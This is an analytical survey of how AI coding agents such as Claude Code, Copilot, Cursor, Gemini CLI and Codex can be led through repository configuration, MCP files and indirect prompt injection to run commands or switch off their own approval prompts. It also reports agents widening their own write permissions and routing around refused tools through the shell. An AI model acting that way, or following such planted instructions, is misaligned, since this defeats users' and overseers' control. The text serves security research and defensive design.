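Up to version 2.0.34, Anthropic mostly fixed the specific route that someone had reported. These fixes worked but left similar routes open. After 1.0.105, Claude Code handled the email address safely but still read it from an untrusted repository. Before the user agreed, it no longer ran `git status` but still ran `git log`.

The repairs in 2.0.65 and 2.0.71 were broader, if Check Point and Sonar describe them correctly. Microsoft also repaired Visual Studio Code by holding back every Git command until the user consents. Waiting for consent means Claude Code can do less to prepare a session in advance, but the resulting delay of a few seconds is a minor drawback.

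Sergey is more critical. He argues that Anthropic released three patches in six months, for CVE-2025-59536, CVE-2026-21852 and CVE-2026-33068, and that each fixed a single setting while nobody reviewed the general practice of accepting risky settings from a project. His count leaves out Sonar's findings, which led to the broadest repair. But his main complaint is about which files may contain a setting, and waiting for consent doesn't address that, because a project's settings still come from the same stranger after the user clicks "yes".

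Waiting for consent also makes the dialog a single point of failure. The permission-mode and worktree vulnerabilities both let a project skip the dialog, and either would have undone much of the fix in 2.0.71. The worktree vulnerability came after that fix, in a feature that saves users from answering the same question again.

Later reports suggest that Git remains a problem. vuln.today's *Claude Code* lists CVE-2026-55607, which let a malicious repository escape Claude Code's sandbox on a Mac by combining worktrees with the `core.fsmonitor` program. Version 2.1.163 fixed it in mid-2026. The same list has a critical entry from April, CVE-2026-35022, about shell commands injected through authentication helpers. It shows no patch for that entry, but its patch information is unreliable, because it also shows none for a vulnerability listed as affecting only versions before 2.1.7.

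On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security published a group of vulnerabilities that it called GitSpawn. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) describes how a repository's Git configuration could make Claude Code and six other coding agents run a program when they ran background Git commands at startup, before any approval prompt. 송's *클로드 코드·코덱스·커서 등 AI 에이전트 8건 결함, .git 설정으로 명령 몰래 실행* (2026), a Korean news report, reports eight flaws across the seven agents, four of them unresolved at the time. If Claude Code was again running Git before any prompt, either the fix in 2.0.71 had missed a command or a later version had reintroduced one before the dialog.

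## What accepting a folder as trusted permits in four coding agents

Anthropic's repairs to Claude Code mostly made risky actions wait until the user had answered the trust dialog, but did not define what the user agrees to by answering yes. Sergey's TrustFall compares four command-line coding agents: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In May 2026, all four started a project's own MCP servers once the user trusted the folder.

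### How the four dialogs differ

Rony Utevsky, who did the research for Adversa, wrote a harmless project that opened the calculator through each of the four agents. This did not involve the model, because the harness starts the servers itself, and a server's command can launch any program. The server runs outside any sandbox with the user's full rights, so a malicious one could read the user's SSH keys or the source code of their other projects.

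| Agent | Does the dialog mention MCP? | Does it list the servers? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Someone who presses Enter without reading the trust prompt gets the same result in all four agents. People who read the prompt learn the most from Gemini CLI's wording.

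Adversa checked the other three agents after Anthropic declined its report on Claude Code. It decided against reporting to each vendor privately because it saw the behavior as a shared convention rather than a bug in one product. TrustFall therefore includes Anthropic's reply but none from Google, Cursor or GitHub.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, tells people who use agents in VS Code to review a repository's MCP configuration before they trust a workspace, but Copilot CLI's dialog didn't indicate that there might be anything to review.

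### Which settings Claude Code accepted from a project

Utevsky examined Claude Code 2.1.129 most closely. Its treatment of a project's settings depended on which setting the project used:

| Setting in the project's files | What it permits | What Claude Code 2.1.129 did |
|---|---|---|
| `autoMode` | The model uses built-in tools without asking | Ignored it |
| `bypassPermissions` | The model works with most prompts turned off | Showed a second, red warning with "No, exit" preselected |
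| `permissions.allow` | The model makes the listed tool calls without asking | Applied it without another prompt |
| `enabledMcpjsonServers` | The named MCP servers start | Applied it without another prompt |
| `enableAllProjectMcpServers` | All the project's MCP servers start | Applied it without another prompt |

Sergey argues that Anthropic put the stronger protection on the less dangerous settings. `bypassPermissions` has no effect until the model uses a tool, while either of the MCP settings runs the attacker's program as soon as the user trusts the folder.

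He also calls the MCP settings strictly more dangerous, which overstates the difference. A shell command from the model has the same rights as an MCP server, and a malicious project can contain text meant to get the model to run such a command. The model might refuse, so the MCP settings give an attacker a more reliable route but no extra rights.

Anthropic replied that the two kinds of setting act on different surfaces. It considers the red warning an additional layer of defense on one surface, and says the warning's absence from the other does not mean that a boundary is missing there. This explains why Anthropic did not regard the difference as a vulnerability, but not why the more direct route to running code has the weaker warning.

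### Whether a yes covers the servers

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to preventing. It holds that the trust dialog is the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration, so a user who chooses "Yes, I trust this folder" consents to all of it, including `.mcp.json` and the project's settings. Claude Code violated that boundary when it started servers before the user answered, but it may start them afterwards.

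The always-refusing test supports Anthropic's position, because no server runs if the user answers no. A practical argument also supports it: developers who trust a project often go on to build or test it, which runs the project author's code with the same rights, and a warning about MCP would not prevent that.

Adversa accepts where Anthropic has drawn the boundary but objects that the dialog doesn't tell the user what she is approving. Before version 2.1, the dialog warned that `.mcp.json` could execute code and let her trust the folder with MCP servers turned off. The newer dialog asks whether she created or trusts the project and says that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". It doesn't mention MCP servers or offer to leave them off.

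Sergey thinks "here" misleads people, because an MCP server can reach files anywhere on the machine. But the word could also describe only where the files are, and "execute" gives some notice. He cites no study of how users understand the dialog, so his claim that they are not making an informed decision is a judgment about the wording.

Anthropic's 2025 fix for hooks gives Adversa a better argument. The fix was a clearer dialog, so Anthropic had already accepted that a user's yes may not cover something the dialog fails to explain. By that standard, removing the explanation of MCP servers reopened the question of whether a yes covers them.

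The loss of the middle option matters at least as much. Someone who wants Claude Code to explain an unfamiliar project needs it to read the files but doesn't need the project's servers. Before version 2.1, that person could let it read the files and refuse the servers without understanding what any of them did.

### What would make the consent informed

Gemini CLI's list of server names is an improvement, but the attacker chooses the names and can call a malicious server `linter` or `prettier`. Showing the command that starts each server would give the user more information, particularly when the attacker has written the whole program into `.mcp.json` and left no separate script for a scanner to find. But many ordinary servers start by downloading a package, and the command then shows only the package's name.

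Sergey proposes a separate MCP server dialog that defaults to refusal, and a one-time approval for each new server. He also wants Claude Code to ignore approval settings in all files inside the project folder, so that those settings cannot replace the user's approval.

An approval should also expire when the project changes. Claude Code remembers trusted folders, so accepting a folder in March could cover a server that someone adds in June, provided the project can still approve it. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, documents a stricter design for its own coding agent. The agent saves an "always allow" answer in the user's own configuration with a fingerprint of the server's definition. If the definition changes, or the user opens a different clone of the project, the agent asks for approval again.

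The editor Zed starts every project in Restricted Mode, marked by an icon in the title bar, instead of first asking whether the user trusts the project. The user can inspect the project's settings and servers before deciding, and someone who only wants to read the code never has to decide. Servers the user has installed for all projects run as usual.

Sergey advises developers who want automatic approval to set it in their user settings, outside the project. But user settings apply to every project on the machine, so setting `enableAllProjectMcpServers` there would also approve the servers in a stranger's project. `enabledMcpjsonServers` is safer, but it approves servers by name, and a malicious project could reuse an approved name, as attackers could with Bun's trusted packages. Sergey also proposes requiring approval for each new server, which would prevent this, but developers who follow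 his advice now don't have that protection.

### How common risky configuration is

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often public projects contain certain risky agent settings. The researchers, all at Red Hat, found 9,295 candidate repositories on GitHub through topic labels, README files, curated lists and plugin marketplaces. They removed duplicates and projects with little agent configuration, which left 3,171. Of these, 511 were collections of *skills* (reusable instructions for an agent). The other 2,660 were "setups" that combined at least two kinds of configuration.

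A scanner searched the files, and a second program checked its findings. An AI model judged the cases that depended on context, and one of the researchers reviewed the results by hand. In 409 setups, or 15.4%, they found at least one of three exposures:

- 260 setups (9.8%) started an MCP server from a package without specifying its version.
- 101 (3.8%) had skills that approved a broad range of tools in advance.
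- 67 (2.5%) had settings that approved a broad class of commands, such as running any Python program.

Missing versions were more common among the 1,063 setups that had MCP configuration, at 24.5%. They also limit what a fingerprint can detect. A package's maintainer, or someone who has stolen the maintainer's account, can publish new code under the same name without changing the server's definition, so nothing would prompt LangChain's agent to ask again. The tarballs in the lockfile attacks likewise changed while their address stayed the same.

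These figures count lines in configuration files, not attacks. A team may have good reasons to let its agent run any Python program, and Kapner and colleagues did not test what happened when anyone used the projects. They also did not count projects that approve their own MCP servers, so the study doesn't show how common the settings in TrustFall are. Their search favored repositories that advertise agent tools, so 15.4% is a poor estimate for GitHub as a whole.

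Disagreement over the AI model's judgments has little effect on the study's overall total. The human reviewer agreed with only 70.7% of those judgments, but the total ranges only from 17.8% to 18.3% of setups, depending on whether none or all of the disputed cases are counted. That total includes formatting problems as well as the three exposures.

A mistake in both programs had a larger effect. They treated a broad approval of `find`, a command that searches for files, as permission to run anything, because `find` has an option that starts other programs. But Claude Code does not extend such approvals to that option. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. Anyone reviewing these files by eye could easily make the same error.

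The study also helps to estimate how much additional prompts would burden users. Only about 40% of the setups had MCP configuration, even in a sample chosen for having agent tools, so a question about MCP servers would not appear in most projects. If the harness remembered the answers, each user would see the question once for each new or changed server. Most of the burden would fall on teams, because every member would have to answer separately, which the approval settings were meant to avoid.

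The greater danger is that users could approve a malicious server out of habit, because most of these prompts would concern harmless ones. Anthropic treats this fatigue as a problem and has been reducing the number of prompts. According to its security documentation from November 2026, interactive sessions now start by default in auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. As Anthropic describes it, that review covers what the agent's model chooses to do, so it presumably doesn't replace a prompt about a server that the harness starts by itself.

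### What Anthropic's rules allowed by late 2026

Anthropic has since restricted one of the settings in Utevsky's comparison. According to Anthropic's settings guide, `bypassPermissions` has had no effect when set in a project's files since version 2.1.257. Before that, it worked when set in any file. This fits Sergey's account of a red warning better than his statement that Anthropic had blocked the setting.

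Other settings in the project's shared file, including `permissions.allow` and most environment variables, take effect only after the user trusts the folder. Rules that forbid an action or require a prompt apply immediately. A mistake about trust therefore tends to leave the agent with fewer permissions, in line with the principle of fail-safe defaults.

Each project can also have a local settings file, `.claude/settings.local.json`, which is meant for one user's preferences and overrides the shared file. Sergey warned that a malicious project could include one. If Git tracks the file, Claude Code now applies the file's `permissions.allow` rules only after the user trusts the folder, since a tracked file probably came with the repository. If Git doesn't track it, Claude Code treats it as the user's own. A project distributed as an archive could contain an untracked settings file, so this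 check may have the same weakness as Git's ownership check.

A trusted project can probably still approve its own MCP servers in some form, but this is less clear. Anthropic's MCP documentation describes an approval prompt for servers in `.mcp.json`, separate from the trust dialog. This prompt may not be new, because the settings Utevsky used exist to answer such a prompt in advance. The same page also refers to approvals "committed to the repository" and connects them with workspace trust.

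Anthropic recognizes the risk elsewhere. Claude Code ignores a project's values for `pluginConfigs`, a setting that fills in details of the plugins a user has installed. According to Anthropic's settings reference, these values end up in commands for hooks and MCP servers, and "a cloned repository must not be able to supply them". Yet a project can define its own hooks and MCP servers. The distinction makes some sense, since a stranger's project should not be able to alter a plugin that the user trusts, but it does little to protect the user from a server that the project defines.

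Administrators can impose stricter rules through managed settings, which take precedence over all others. Sergey recommends using them to turn off `enableAllProjectMcpServers`, empty the list in `enabledMcpjsonServers` and set a fixed list in `permissions.allow`. Turning off `enableAllProjectMcpServers` works because the managed value replaces the project's. But Claude Code combines most lists from different files, so a project can still add entries to `permissions.allow` unless the administrator also sets `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`. Claude Code appears to combine the `enabledMcpjsonServers` lists too, in which case an empty managed list would block nothing. To exclude project servers altogether, an administrator can use `strictPluginOnlyCustomization`, which can stop Claude Code from loading `.mcp.json`.

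### Headless mode

In headless mode, an agent runs without an interactive terminal, so it can't show a dialog. People often use this mode to review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. On a public project, these may come from strangers. If the pipeline runs the agent on a stranger's version of the files, the stranger also supplies the agent's configuration.

Utevsky tested this with Anthropic's official action for running Claude Code on GitHub. The action turned on project MCP servers automatically, so the attack needed only an `.mcp.json` file. Within seconds, the server defined in that file sent all the pipeline's environment variables to an outside address, including a fake secret he had planted. Adversa owned the test repository, so the result shows the attack works but not how many real pipelines are exposed. Exposure depends on which credentials a pipeline makes available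 when it runs on an outsider's changes.

In June 2026, Anthropic's documentation stated that the `-p` option, which starts a headless run, disabled trust verification unless the run also used `--worktree`. By November, Anthropic had stated more plainly that headless runs therefore load a project's MCP servers without asking, even in a folder that nobody has trusted. In such a folder, according to Anthropic, a headless run still ignores any plugin marketplaces the project declares.

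Claude Code guards against one way of stealing credentials through `.mcp.json`, in which a project defines a remote server whose address or headers include the value of an environment variable. It leaves well-known credentials such as `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` and `NPM_TOKEN` blank there. But it recognizes them by name, so it would still send a secret stored in a variable called `API_KEY`. The guard also covers only remote servers, whereas the server in Utevsky's test ran locally and read the environment variables directly.

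A pipeline has no user to give consent, so it relies on the decisions of whoever set it up. That person can restrict the agent to changes that someone has already reviewed, as Sergey recommends, and keep publishing keys and cloud credentials off the machine that runs it. Reviewers should look for changes to `.mcp.json` in particular.

The command-line options `--strict-mcp-config` and `--setting-sources` also help. The first makes Claude Code load only the servers named when the run starts, and the second can exclude the project's settings altogether. Either protects against strangers better than `disabledMcpjsonServers`, a list of blocked server names that a stranger can avoid by picking another name.

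Most of Anthropic's cloud sessions also load a project's MCP servers without asking the user, but Anthropic runs the sessions it hosts in isolated virtual machines with limited network access and keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside them. A malicious server can still start there, but it has much less to steal and fewer places to send what it takes.

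## Agents that can edit the configuration their harness obeys

Even a developer who opens only her own projects can end up with an `.mcp.json` she didn't write, because her agent may create one. Editing project files is most of what a coding agent does, so many harnesses let it do this without asking each time. Some of those files are configuration, and when the harness or the editor next reads one, it may start a program listed in the file or stop asking for approval.

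```
model → shell tool → approval check → command runs
model → editing tool → configuration file → harness reads it → command runs
```

The approval check guards only the first route. The second route would still work if the check rejected every command, so it is an alternate path. It also has the same two stages as Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara example.

Without writing to the project, the attacker can put instructions in a web page, a bug report or a dependency's source code and wait for the agent to read them. This technique is called *indirect prompt injection*. The trust dialog doesn't help, because the user was right to trust her own folder.

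### Two agents in a study of eight

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents, which they didn't name because they were still reporting problems to the vendors. They recorded the messages between each agent and its model, watched which files changed, and read or reverse-engineered the code where they could. In five of the agents, they could run any command without any user approval.

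Two of their findings were about configuration. One agent's editing tool could change a file in the workspace (the open project folder) that contained the setting for turning approval on or off. Another agent could write `mcp.json`, which holds the commands that start MCP servers. The first is worse in one respect, because turning approval off removes every later prompt, while changing `mcp.json` runs the commands in that file but leaves the other prompts on.

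Most of the agents asked for permission before writing outside the workspace but not inside it. That makes sense for source code, since a bad edit usually does no harm until somebody runs the program, but not for a configuration file, which can affect the whole machine from inside the workspace. Most of the agents also mishandled symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, so an attacker could get around the workspace boundary.

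Some vendors told Lee and colleagues that certain behavior was intended, largely because the attack begins with a user action. The researchers replied that this action can be as ordinary as searching the web or cloning a repository. Their reply seems right, since a user who asks for a web search hasn't agreed to let the agent follow any instructions in the results.

These two findings probably repeat product cases covered below. Both were duplicates of earlier reports. The approval setting named in the paper belongs to VS Code's chat feature, so the first agent is very likely GitHub Copilot. The second agent closely resembles Cursor.

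### Copilot could turn off its own prompts

Copilot's agent mode in VS Code saved each edit to disk before asking the user to keep or undo it. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that "keep" did nothing, because the file had already changed. The user could still undo an edit to source code before running it. But VS Code reloads its settings whenever the settings file changes, so an edit to that file took effect before the user could review it.

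The ordinary release of VS Code included an experimental setting that turned off all of Copilot's confirmations. *GitHub Copilot*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how injected instructions could get Copilot to turn this setting on in the project's settings file. Copilot then ran shell commands without asking for confirmation.

A researcher at GitHub got a similar result by having Copilot change the command that starts an MCP server, this time in the user's settings, outside the project. The calculator opened before he could review the change. GitHub considers this attack easier to notice than others he found because the edit is visible on the screen, but the command has already run by the time the user sees it.

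The official record confirms only part of Rehberger's post. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) covers CVE-2025-53773, credits Rehberger and two other researchers, and rates its severity 7.8 out of 10. It classifies the problem as command injection but doesn't explain how it worked. It lists only Visual Studio 2022, a different program from VS Code, with a fix in version 17.14.12 on 12 August. The evidence linking this CVE to the approval setting therefore comes from Embrace The Red, which also reports that Microsoft's August updates fixed the problem.

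Around that time, VS Code's developers stopped the agent from editing files outside the workspace and, according to GitHub, added a dialog that the user must accept before an MCP server starts. Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), released on 11 September, introduced a confirmation before the agent edits certain files. By default these include *dotfiles*, whose names begin with a dot and which often hold configuration. The release also renamed the setting that turns off all confirmations, so anyone who had used it had to turn it on again, and added a warning the first time the setting takes effect.

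### Cursor checked edits but not new files

Cursor, an AI code editor, asked for approval before its agent edited an existing dotfile but not before it created a new one. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025), if a project had no `.cursor/mcp.json` file, an attacker could get the agent to create one without approval, and Cursor would run the command in it. Cursor's developers fixed this in version 1.3.9.

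SecurityWeek gives the vulnerability a severity of 8.6 and reports that Aim Labs discovered it. Aim Labs found that Cursor, like Copilot, applied suggested edits to the MCP file before the user accepted them.

Tenable's *CVE-2025-54130* describes a second instance of the same omission, in which the agent creates one of the editor's own settings files, such as `.vscode/settings.json`, instead of an MCP file. The attacker relies on an ordinary editor feature unrelated to AI. Version 1.3.9 fixed this as well.

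The IDEsaster findings of December 2025 were about ordinary editor features used in this way. Tenable links its record to a news report from that month about 30 flaws in AI tools. The number of distinct developer mistakes may be smaller, because one mistake can have several records. For example, Cursor's two records both come from a missing check on new files.

### An approval that survived a change

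Check Point Research found that Cursor tied a stored approval to the name of an MCP entry and didn't check whether the entry's command or arguments had changed (CVE-2025-54136). If a user had approved a harmless server, somebody else who could edit the project could replace the server's command, and Cursor would run the new command whenever the user opened the project.

Debian's *CVE-2025-54136* lists Cursor versions up to 1.2.4 as affected. The attacker could be a collaborator on a shared repository or anyone able to write files on the victim's machine. A hijacked agent with an unrestricted editing tool could also write those files. According to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), Cursor 1.3 asks for approval again every time a configuration entry changes.

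This was a broken check by the always-refusing test, because the changed server wouldn't have run if Cursor had refused every server. Bun's list of trusted packages had a similar weakness because it also relied on a name. The fix works whether a collaborator or an agent changed the entry, so it provides some protection even if the agent finds an unguarded way to write the file.

### A rule in the program or a rule in the prompt

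An agent can expand its own permissions even when no attacker is involved. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *What May an Agent Change About Itself?*, describe a case in which a user asked an agent to create a file. The agent wasn't allowed to write in the user's home directory, so it added the directory to its list of writable locations and then created the file. It could do this because its harness gave it a tool that could change any field in its configuration.

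Hossain and Mahmud propose deciding field by field what an agent may change. It may change *capability* fields, which control what it can do, such as which tools are enabled. It may not change *scope* fields, which control where it can act and who can reach it, or *gate* fields, which control the checks themselves. They enforce this with what they call a *containment floor*, a rule in the configuration tool that refuses to save changes to six fields:

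| Field | What it controls | What the floor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| `writeRoots` | Folders the agent's file tools may write to | Any change |
| `allowFrom` | Who may send the agent messages | Any change |
| `server.host` | Network address where the agent accepts requests | Any change |
| `server.tokenEnv` | Which environment variable holds the access token | Any change |
| `policy.deny` | Commands the agent may not run | Any change |
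| `untrusted.onMutate` | Whether the agent may write after reading untrusted content | Only the value that turns this check off |

The floor blocks most changes, even those that would tighten a limit, because the tool can't always distinguish a narrower value from a wider one. It blocks them even when the owner asks in conversation, since a message doesn't prove who sent it. The owner has to edit the file herself to change one of these fields.

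The experiment compared this floor with written prohibitions in the agent's instructions. Hossain and Mahmud gave gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, six requests that named a protected change and six that only described a goal. One of the second group asked to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, for which the shortest route was to change `server.host`. Every request gave the agent permission to change its settings. The model received each one six times, or three times for the combined prompt. The table shows how often a protected value ended up in the file:

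| Protection | Requests that named the change | Requests that described a goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the six fields | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Prompt describing the forbidden effects | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt with both | 1 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Floor | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each prompt worked only against requests phrased in similar terms. When the prompt prohibited changes to `server.tokenEnv` by name, the model still changed that field all six times when asked to use the token variable that a secrets manager exports. Combining the two prompts reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them. The floor checks the change the agent is trying to save, so the request's wording doesn't affect it.

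The floor's zeros were guaranteed, because the tool never saves a change it refuses. The attempts are more informative, because they show that the floor was tested. Across both models and two versions of the tool's descriptions, the models attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 cases. In an earlier test of another check in the same harness, Hossain and Mahmud showed agents six hostile pages, but no model attempted a forbidden action, so the perfect score revealed nothing about that check.

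The prompt results are weaker evidence. The 36 cases are six requests repeated six times each, so they aren't independent, and the only other model tested was a small one that was given each request once. The overall rate without protection, 25 of 72, also depends on the permission included in each request. In pilot runs without that permission, the OpenAI model changed nothing. The original incident with the home directory didn't recur in 24 attempts. Still, the contrast between the two prompts is large and appeared in both runs.

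The floor didn't noticeably interfere with legitimate changes, which succeeded in 22 of 35 cases with it and 21 of 36 without any protection. In both conditions, failures often happened because the agent misunderstood the configuration format.

### Whether a list of protected items repeats the fault

A list of protected files or fields covers only what its developers thought to include, so it can have the same fault it was meant to fix. VS Code had this problem within two months of adding a confirmation for sensitive files. GitHub's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025) describes how a Copilot Chat agent could still edit files such as `.vscode/settings.json` without triggering the check. Version 0.32.5 fixed this by guarding the creation of files in much the same way as changes to existing ones. Cursor's developers had fixed the same omission about three months earlier.

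Microsoft also lists CVE-2025-62449, a mistake in handling file paths that made it possible to bypass these protections. It was fixed in the same version, so it may be another record of the same problem. Microsoft's record for CVE-2025-62453 describes a bypass in which the attacker puts a malicious file in a repository and waits for the user to ask Copilot to review it.

GitHub's *Potential Remote Code Execution via .code-workspace* (2025) reports that Roo Code, another coding agent for VS Code, protected the `.vscode` folder but not certain `.code-workspace` files, which can also contain settings and tasks. An attacker could exploit this only if the user had let the agent write files without approval. Version 3.26.0 fixed the vulnerability.

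Hossain and Mahmud nearly made a similar mistake. The `writeRoots` field moved within the configuration during development, and a floor tied to its old location would have missed it. They now search for the field's name anywhere in the value the agent is trying to save.

Their floor has a safeguard that the file lists lack. The configuration tool has an allowlist of fields the agent may set, so a new field is off limits until a developer adds it. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. A developer can still create a gap by adding a field to the allowlist without realizing that it sets a limit. Hossain and Mahmud suggest recording each field's class in the schema, which defines what the configuration may contain, and deriving both lists from the schema. They haven't built this yet.

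They also tried 17 changes that might get around the floor, such as different spellings and protected fields hidden inside larger values. The tool rejected nine and saved eight. Of those eight, only the ones that gave the agent a shell could widen a limit, because the agent could use the shell to rewrite the configuration file directly. They say any capability that can change a protected field should be treated as a scope field, but the floor doesn't apply this rule to the shell. Checking the configuration when the harness loads it would close this route, but they haven't built that either.

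An editor can't easily use an allowlist for files, because agents have to create new files as part of their work. The editor's developers also don't know every program that will read the project folder. Embrace The Red points out that developers often use several agents on the same project, so one agent could change another's configuration. VS Code's rule about dotfiles covers many such files without naming them, but on its own it would miss `binding.gyp`, which can also contain commands and doesn't begin with a dot.

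Embrace The Red recommends asking the user to approve every edit before it takes effect, which avoids the need for a list of files. But many people would find the prompts tiresome and turn on automatic approval. Microsoft's *CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, which covers CVE-2026-65675, describes an attack that depends on automatic approval and makes the agent write outside the workspace.

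A program can instead check its configuration before acting on it, as Cursor's fix does for changed MCP entries and the unbuilt load-time check would. Its developers then only have to know which of its settings are dangerous, not every way an agent, script or collaborator might write to the file.

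## Tool permissions compared with the results an agent can still reach

Coding agents give a model separate tools for reading files, editing them and running shell commands, and many harnesses let the user permit or deny each tool by name. If a user denies the editing tool but permits the shell, the agent still has an alternate path to changing her files, because a shell command can write to them. The user may wrongly believe she has prevented such changes.

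*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that developers at Zup, a technology company, blocked their coding agent from deleting files directly, then found that it could still delete them through the unrestricted shell.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three finished products, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. They first replaced the model with a script that made fixed tool calls, to see what each harness would block regardless of the model's behavior. In the mode that turns off approval prompts, Gemini CLI's file tool still blocked writes outside the workspace, but a shell command wrote to the same place. The other two agents' file tools didn't block such writes in that mode. In their more cautious modes, Codex CLI relies on a sandbox and Claude Code on an approval prompt.

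They then repeated the test with a real model. In all five runs with Gemini CLI, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Nobody had planted instructions to get around the refusal.

Network access showed the same pattern. Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the address when the agent uses their built-in tool for fetching web pages, but a scripted shell command reached an internal server in both products and in Codex CLI. With a real model, Codex CLI's agent did this in five of five runs and Gemini CLI's in one, while Claude Code's never tried. Li and colleagues used the same model throughout, so they attribute the differences to the instructions and tools each harness gives it. The sample is small, and they calculate that five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

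### Measuring outcomes instead of settings

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) propose describing an agent by the results it can produce. They start from a fixed list of outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file. For each outcome, they look for the smallest group of participants that can cause that outcome by any route. A participant is a person or model whose action or decision the outcome requires: the agent, the user who approves a request, or a second model that reviews it. The harness's fixed rules don't count as participants.

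They then calculate two numbers for each configuration of an agent:

v = (outcomes the configuration can reach) / (outcomes on the list)

m = (sum of the fewest participants needed for each reachable outcome) / (reachable outcomes)

So v measures how much the whole system can do, and m measures how many participants, on average, must act together to do it. Because m counts the fewest participants needed for each outcome, an approval prompt on one path doesn't change m if the agent can take another path alone. In the notation of the first section, if C is the set of paths that need the user's approval, the count for e is one whenever the agent can take some path in P(e) − C by itself.

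The list has 599 outcomes in 46 categories, covering files, processes, networks, accounts, databases and software releases. Chen and colleagues define each one by its result. A deployment counts only if the running application changes, and a deletion counts only if the intended files are gone and the others remain. They produced every outcome in a controlled environment, and read the source code of Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, to work out which routes each of 13 configurations leaves open.

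Codex's Ask mode, in which the user approves requests for access beyond the sandbox, shows how the calculation works. The agent can reach 318 outcomes alone and needs the user for another 279. Two are out of reach. Therefore

v = 597 / 599 = 0.997

m = (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = (318 + 558) / 597 = 1.467

In Codex's Full Access mode, the agent can reach all 599 outcomes without the user, so v and m are both 1. The mode's main effect is that the agent no longer needs the user to reach 279 of these outcomes. It adds only two outcomes that were unreachable before.

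The table gives the results for most configurations. The columns headed one, two and three show how many outcomes have a smallest sufficient group of exactly that many participants.

| Configuration | One | Two | Three | Unreachable | v | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask; Codex Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build; OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
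| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.857 |
| Gemini Default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.837 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.092 |

### Two plan modes with the same name

OpenCode and Gemini CLI both have a Plan mode for working out what to do before doing it. OpenCode's Plan mode denies the agent ordinary use of the file-editing tool, but the agent can still reach the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode, which allows editing. In both modes, it can reach all of them without anyone's help.

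The agent keeps the shell in Plan mode, and OpenCode doesn't sandbox it. The agent can also hand work to helper agents, some of which still have the editing tool. Even the Explore helper, which is meant for looking through the code, can reach all 537 outcomes through the shell. Adding helpers therefore adds agents that can act alone without adding a check. Li and colleagues found something similar in the three products they tested. In all 45 runs, a helper agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could.

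Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, which reduces the number of reachable outcomes from 552 to 76. Most of those 76 involve reading. The agent can no longer delete a file because none of its remaining tools can do so.

Whether OpenCode's Plan mode is flawed depends on its purpose, as with Tarn's prompt. Denying the editing tool is reasonable if the developers only wanted to discourage the model from editing before it has a plan. But Plan mode doesn't guarantee that files stay unchanged, and a user who switches to it for that purpose has no reason to suspect this from the name.

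The size of the contrast depends partly on which outcomes are on the list. Many of the 599 are jobs that people normally do with command-line programs, so removing the shell was bound to eliminate a large share of them. If the list had more reading tasks, the drop for Gemini CLI would be smaller, but OpenCode's two modes would probably still match.

### Reviews and the routes they cover

A control can either make an outcome unreachable or require another participant's involvement. That requirement must apply to every route that would otherwise need fewer participants.

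Gemini CLI's other modes, Default, Auto-edit and Yolo, all reach the same 552 outcomes, but the user has to take part in 473 of them in Default, 382 in Auto-edit and seven in Yolo. An optional setting adds a second model that reviews the agent's actions. Chen and colleagues found that nearly every route passes through this review, so turning it on raises m by almost one in each mode and leaves v unchanged. Only 11 outcomes finish before the review.

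The reviews in Codex and OpenCode covered less. Codex has a rule that sends certain deletion commands for review, or rejects them in Full Access, but the agent could make the same deletions in forms that the rule didn't examine or recognize. It could therefore delete files inside the workspace without review in any mode. In Ask and Auto, Codex's sandbox still prevented the agent from deleting files outside the workspace without a reviewer.

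OpenCode asks the user before certain commands touch files outside the workspace, but its check also failed to recognize some equivalent commands. OpenCode has no sandbox behind the check, so the agent could then delete those files without asking. The effect of missing a command therefore differed between the two products, depending on whether anything else limited what the command could reach. Chen and colleagues reported both problems privately on 25 September 2026 and note that neither vendor had confirmed them.

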